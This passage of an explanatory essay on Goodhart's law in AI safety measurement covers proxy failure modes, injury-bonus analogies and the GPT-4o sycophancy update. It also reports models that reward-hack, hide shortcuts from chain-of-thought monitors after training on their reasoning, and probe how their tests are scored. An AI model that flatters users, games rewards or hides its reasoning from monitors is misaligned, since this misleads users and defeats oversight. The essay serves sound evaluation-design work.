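Here V is the variance of true safety between models and E is the variance of the error. If V and E are equal, the fraction is one half. A model chosen because it scored 40 points above average would then be expected to be only 20 points above average in safety, because top scorers tend to have errors that raise their scores as well as above-average safety.

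A developer that knows the size of the error can correct for this by halving the top scorer's lead, so *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest of the four to deal with. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that it is only the ordinary error of any imperfect measure and misses the point of the law. The objection seems fair, because the top scorer is still the developer's best choice.

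Errors that are occasionally enormous do more damage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme differences in the goal, a higher score among the top scorers can go with a worse result. For a simpler example, let true safety and ordinary error each have a standard deviation of 10 points. One model in 100 has also seen the test's answers during training, which adds 100 points to its score and nothing to its safety. If the developer releases the top scorer, its average safety is:

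| Models tested | Points above average, no leaked answers | Points above average, with leaked answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 10 |
| 100 | 18 | 8 |

Testing more models makes the released one safer when no test answers have leaked. But with leaks, choosing from 100 models gives a worse result than choosing from 10, because there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 was exposed to the test answers.

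Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a proxy outside the range in which anyone has checked that it tracks the goal. Among models that refuse between 70% and 90% of harmful requests, the ones that refuse more may well be safer. But a developer that pushes the refusal rate to 99.9% could end up with a model that won't tell a parent what to do when a child has swallowed bleach.

In causal Goodhart, a developer improves the proxy in a way that doesn't improve the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, but training a model to write longer answers may only add words. Similarly, chatbots that mention a crisis line may give better answers to suicidal users overall, but a developer that adds a crisis line number to every reply will improve the proxy without changing the rest of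 the answer. Suppressing extra heartbeats likewise improved a proxy but didn't save heart patients.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone with a different goal exploits the proxy. In a story that may be a legend, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, if an AI developer paid a contractor according to a model's safety score, the contractor might train the model on the test questions.

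The model itself can also be the adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes its models as too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, but says later ones might be able to. Four years later, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored.

### How a stopgap becomes a target

A company can end up pursuing a score in place of safety without anyone choosing to. It typically happens in five steps:

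1. A decision is due before outcomes can inform it.
2. The developer adopts a proxy for the time being.
3. Managers attach a release threshold, a bonus or a training reward to the proxy.
4. People and training processes optimise it.
5. The proxy stops tracking harm, and too few outcomes occur for anyone to notice.

For some harms, a developer can observe outcomes before making a decision. A developer worried about fraud can release a model to a few users and count cases within weeks. Nobody can do that for biological attacks, so decisions about them have to come before the outcomes.

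A developer can reasonably adopt a proxy provisionally, but has to keep treating it as provisional. For example, the developer could set a release threshold to expire on a fixed date unless someone has shown that the test still predicts misbehaviour in real use.

Rewards are partly avoidable. A developer can measure something without training on it or paying anyone for it. A release threshold is harder to give up, because a test that can never delay a release does little for safety. But even a threshold creates pressure. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the developer makes small changes after each failure and tests again, the chance that one of 20 equally unsafe versions passes is

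1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the amount of optimisation also matters. Choosing between two finished models by their test scores involves very little optimisation, while using the score as a reward in millions of training steps involves a great deal. A test that is good for comparing models can therefore be a bad training reward.

It is hardest to discover that a proxy has stopped tracking harm when the harm is rare. Suppose a serious harm occurs once in 20 years on average, and a developer's safety scores improve so much that it expects one in 200 years. The chance of five years without an incident is 97.5% if the developer is right and 78% if the scores have lost all connection with harm. After five such years, someone who began with 50% confidence in the scores should have only 56%. If the harm were a common type of fraud, the developer could discover its mistake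 in days.

### Rewards for low injury counts

The BP refinery in Texas City tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness before the 2005 explosion, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Injury rates were already poor evidence of explosion risk, and bonuses could make them poor evidence of injuries too.

Suppose each of 50 workers gets $100 if nobody in the group reports an injury all year. They can earn the bonus by avoiding injuries or by not reporting them. A worker who reports a sprained wrist loses $100 and costs the other 49 a total of $4,900.

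Managers have similar incentives when customers choose contractors by their injury rates. The Safety Mag's *Three key problems with that one safety metric* lists ways to lower the rate without making anyone safer, such as reclassifying an injury as less severe, leaving out borderline cases, or choosing which contractors' hours to include. In a company with four recordable injuries, reclassifying one as first aid lowers the rate by 25%.

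GAO estimated from a survey that 22% of US manufacturers rewarded low injury rates in 2010. Experts and industry officials told GAO that these rewards may discourage reporting. But GAO found only two studies that had tested this, and neither found a link.

Workers leave many injuries unreported. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 US studies in which 20% to 91% of workers had not reported an injury or illness. The range is wide partly because the studies asked different questions. The 20% comes from apprentice carpenters asked about reporting any work injury to their employer, and the 91% from nursing-home workers who hadn't claimed compensation for back pain.

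These figures don't show that bonuses cause underreporting, since workers also stay silent because reporting takes time or the injury seems minor. In the carpenters' study, according to the review, reporting was higher where workers were rewarded for avoiding injury and lower where injured workers were disciplined. Fear also appears in many of the other studies as a reason for not reporting. The evidence that punishment suppresses reports is therefore stronger than the evidence that bonuses do, though two studies that found no link with bonuses are far too few to rule one out.

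GAO also describes rewards for pointing out hazards or suggesting improvements, which 14% of manufacturers offered. These give workers a reason to report more. They can also be gamed, because a worker paid for each hazard may report many trivial ones, but managers can at least see what was reported.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's pre-release review.

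OpenAI trains its models by rating their answers and making highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The update added ratings from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These are a sensible proxy for helpfulness, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

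Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the model because the users had reacted well, and now says that decision was wrong.

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to help train the model and as one of the measures in its trial with users. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in such a trial, whether it wins approval with better answers or with flattery.

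It is harder to say how much weight the testers' unease deserved. If testers feel uneasy about 80% of bad updates and 20% of good ones, their unease should multiply the odds that an update is bad by four. If they feel uneasy about most updates, good or bad, it should barely change the odds. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had worried about updates that turned out well, so their warning may seem clearer in hindsight than it was.

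By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see from real use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Flattery was easy to catch because it appeared in many conversations and users could recognise it. But a model that gradually made people dependent on it could earn good ratings for months. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), acknowledges that the company relied too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

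The ratings don't fully explain the problem, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI thinks several changes may have contributed. OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy, although its staff had already discussed it. Such a test would have been another proxy, and it might well have stopped the release.

### Training on a model's written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use monitors to check it for signs of cheating. Models sometimes take shortcuts to earn a training reward, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Monitors can easily catch a shortcut that the model discusses in its reasoning.

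That can change if developers train on the reasoning itself. To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small existing training run that wasn't part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Rose by 26% |
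| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer that counted only the words would have concluded that the model was cheating far less. If the signs in the solutions are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, that number rose from 100 to 126. The shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. So most of the 61% fall in words probably came from the model writing less about each shortcut, and only a little from its mentioning fewer of them.

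Google also ran a comparable training run in which it hid the reasoning from the training process. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the fall in mentions, although each condition had only one run. Training on the reasoning may not have caused the rise in shortcuts themselves, since a model can learn to take more shortcuts in any training that rewards them.

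Training on the reasoning damaged a measure that people need to detect other problems. It is sensible to punish a model for what it did wrong, but a model punished for what it writes about its behaviour can avoid the punishment by writing something else.

### The case for using proxies anyway

Proxies are still worth using despite these problems. The developer in the earlier example could detect within weeks that dangerous answers had halved, but would need decades to detect that the harm had halved. If it refused to use the number of dangerous answers because that number might mislead, it would have to make almost every release decision in those decades without any measurement.

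A proxy can also be useful after optimisation has damaged it. Suppose 20 of every 100 model updates are dangerous, and a test catches 70% of those while wrongly stopping 10% of the sound ones. After years of training against the test, it catches only 20% of the dangerous updates:

| | Dangerous updates released | Sound updates released | Share of released updates that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
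| No test | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Test when new | 6 | 72 | 8% |
| Test after years of optimisation | 16 | 72 | 18% |

Even the worn-out test stops four dangerous updates, though it also delays eight sound ones. The greater danger is that the developer still believes the 8% figure. It might then drop a monitor or give the model access to more systems, and so cause more harm than it would have without a test.

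Optimising a proxy often improves the real goal as well. In the first example of random error, each extra point of score still meant half a point more safety. Goodhart's law is a tendency whose strength depends on the kind of error and how hard the proxy is optimised.

### Keeping some measures out of training

One remedy is to train on some measures and reserve others for checking the result. Google has a rule of this kind. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi quotes Google's statement that it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. Google does use their findings to repair training environments in which models can cheat. These repairs also put some pressure on the model, but they remove the opportunity to cheat instead of punishing the model for revealing it.

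The rule is easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of the written reasoning in training to Anthropic's reward function. The error affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed. Developers therefore need automatic checks that the reward function never has access to the reserved measure.

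Penalizing only a model's final answers may still change its reasoning, because the model uses the same internal machinery for both. *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* reports experiments in which this happened. Early in training, the model noted in its reasoning that it had seen the code that would check its answer. Later in training, it worked through the problem again without mentioning the code.

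A reserved test also becomes a target if the developer uses it to decide on releases and keeps making changes until a model passes. The developer can limit this with a second test on fresh prompts, used only once, after a model has passed the first. In the earlier example, this lowers the chance that an unsafe model gets through from 64% to about 3% (0.64 × 0.05). The second test helps catch unsafe models that passed the first by luck, but it doesn't help if both tests have the same blind spot.

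### Using proxies that fail in different ways

A developer can reduce shared blind spots by combining measures that have little in common, such as a fixed set of prompts, attacks by skilled testers and a random sample of real conversations. Three tests that each miss 20% of dangerous updates would together miss 0.8% if their failures were independent. If all three give higher scores to polite wording, they could still miss almost 20%. In April 2025, OpenAI's user ratings and user trial shared a blind spot in this way, while its testers relied on a different kind of judgement.

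Averaging the measures into one score would lose much of this advantage, because a very good result on one could offset a bad result on another. The developer could instead block a release if any one measure gives a bad result. OpenAI has made a similar promise to block launches over behaviour problems based on proxy measurements or testers' judgement, even when user trials look good.

Using more tests causes more false alarms. If each of five independent tests wrongly stops 5% of sound updates, together they stop 23%. A company losing money on those delays will be tempted to overrule the tests, so it should decide in advance who may overrule them and record what happens each time they do. After enough releases, that record would also show how often its testers' unease turned out to matter.

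### Scheduled checks against outcomes

Even varied, held-out proxies can stop tracking the harm they stand in for, so someone needs to compare them with a measure closer to that harm. The date of the comparison and the result that would make the developer replace the proxy should be set in advance, because a developer with good scores otherwise has little reason to check.

An employer that rewards low injury rates could also survey its workers confidentially every year. If recorded injuries had fallen by 30% while the number of injuries reported in the survey stayed the same, the employer would know that the reward was discouraging workers from reporting injuries. The survey results must not affect anyone's bonus, or workers will have the same reason not to report injuries in the survey.

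AI developers can check common misbehaviour in the same way, often with small samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise like Google's, where the share of shortcuts that went unmentioned grew from 11.2% to 36.4%, reviewers would need to examine about 41 shortcuts from the beginning of training and 41 from the end. They would have to find the shortcuts by inspecting the model's solutions, because searching its reasoning would miss the unmentioned ones.

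For biological attacks, developers can check only earlier links in the chain, such as whether skilled testers who didn't help design a filter can get past it. If those testers start to succeed while the filter's benchmark score stays high, the developer has found the problem before an attacker does. If they keep failing, the filter has passed a harder test than the benchmark, but nobody yet knows how many attacks it prevents.
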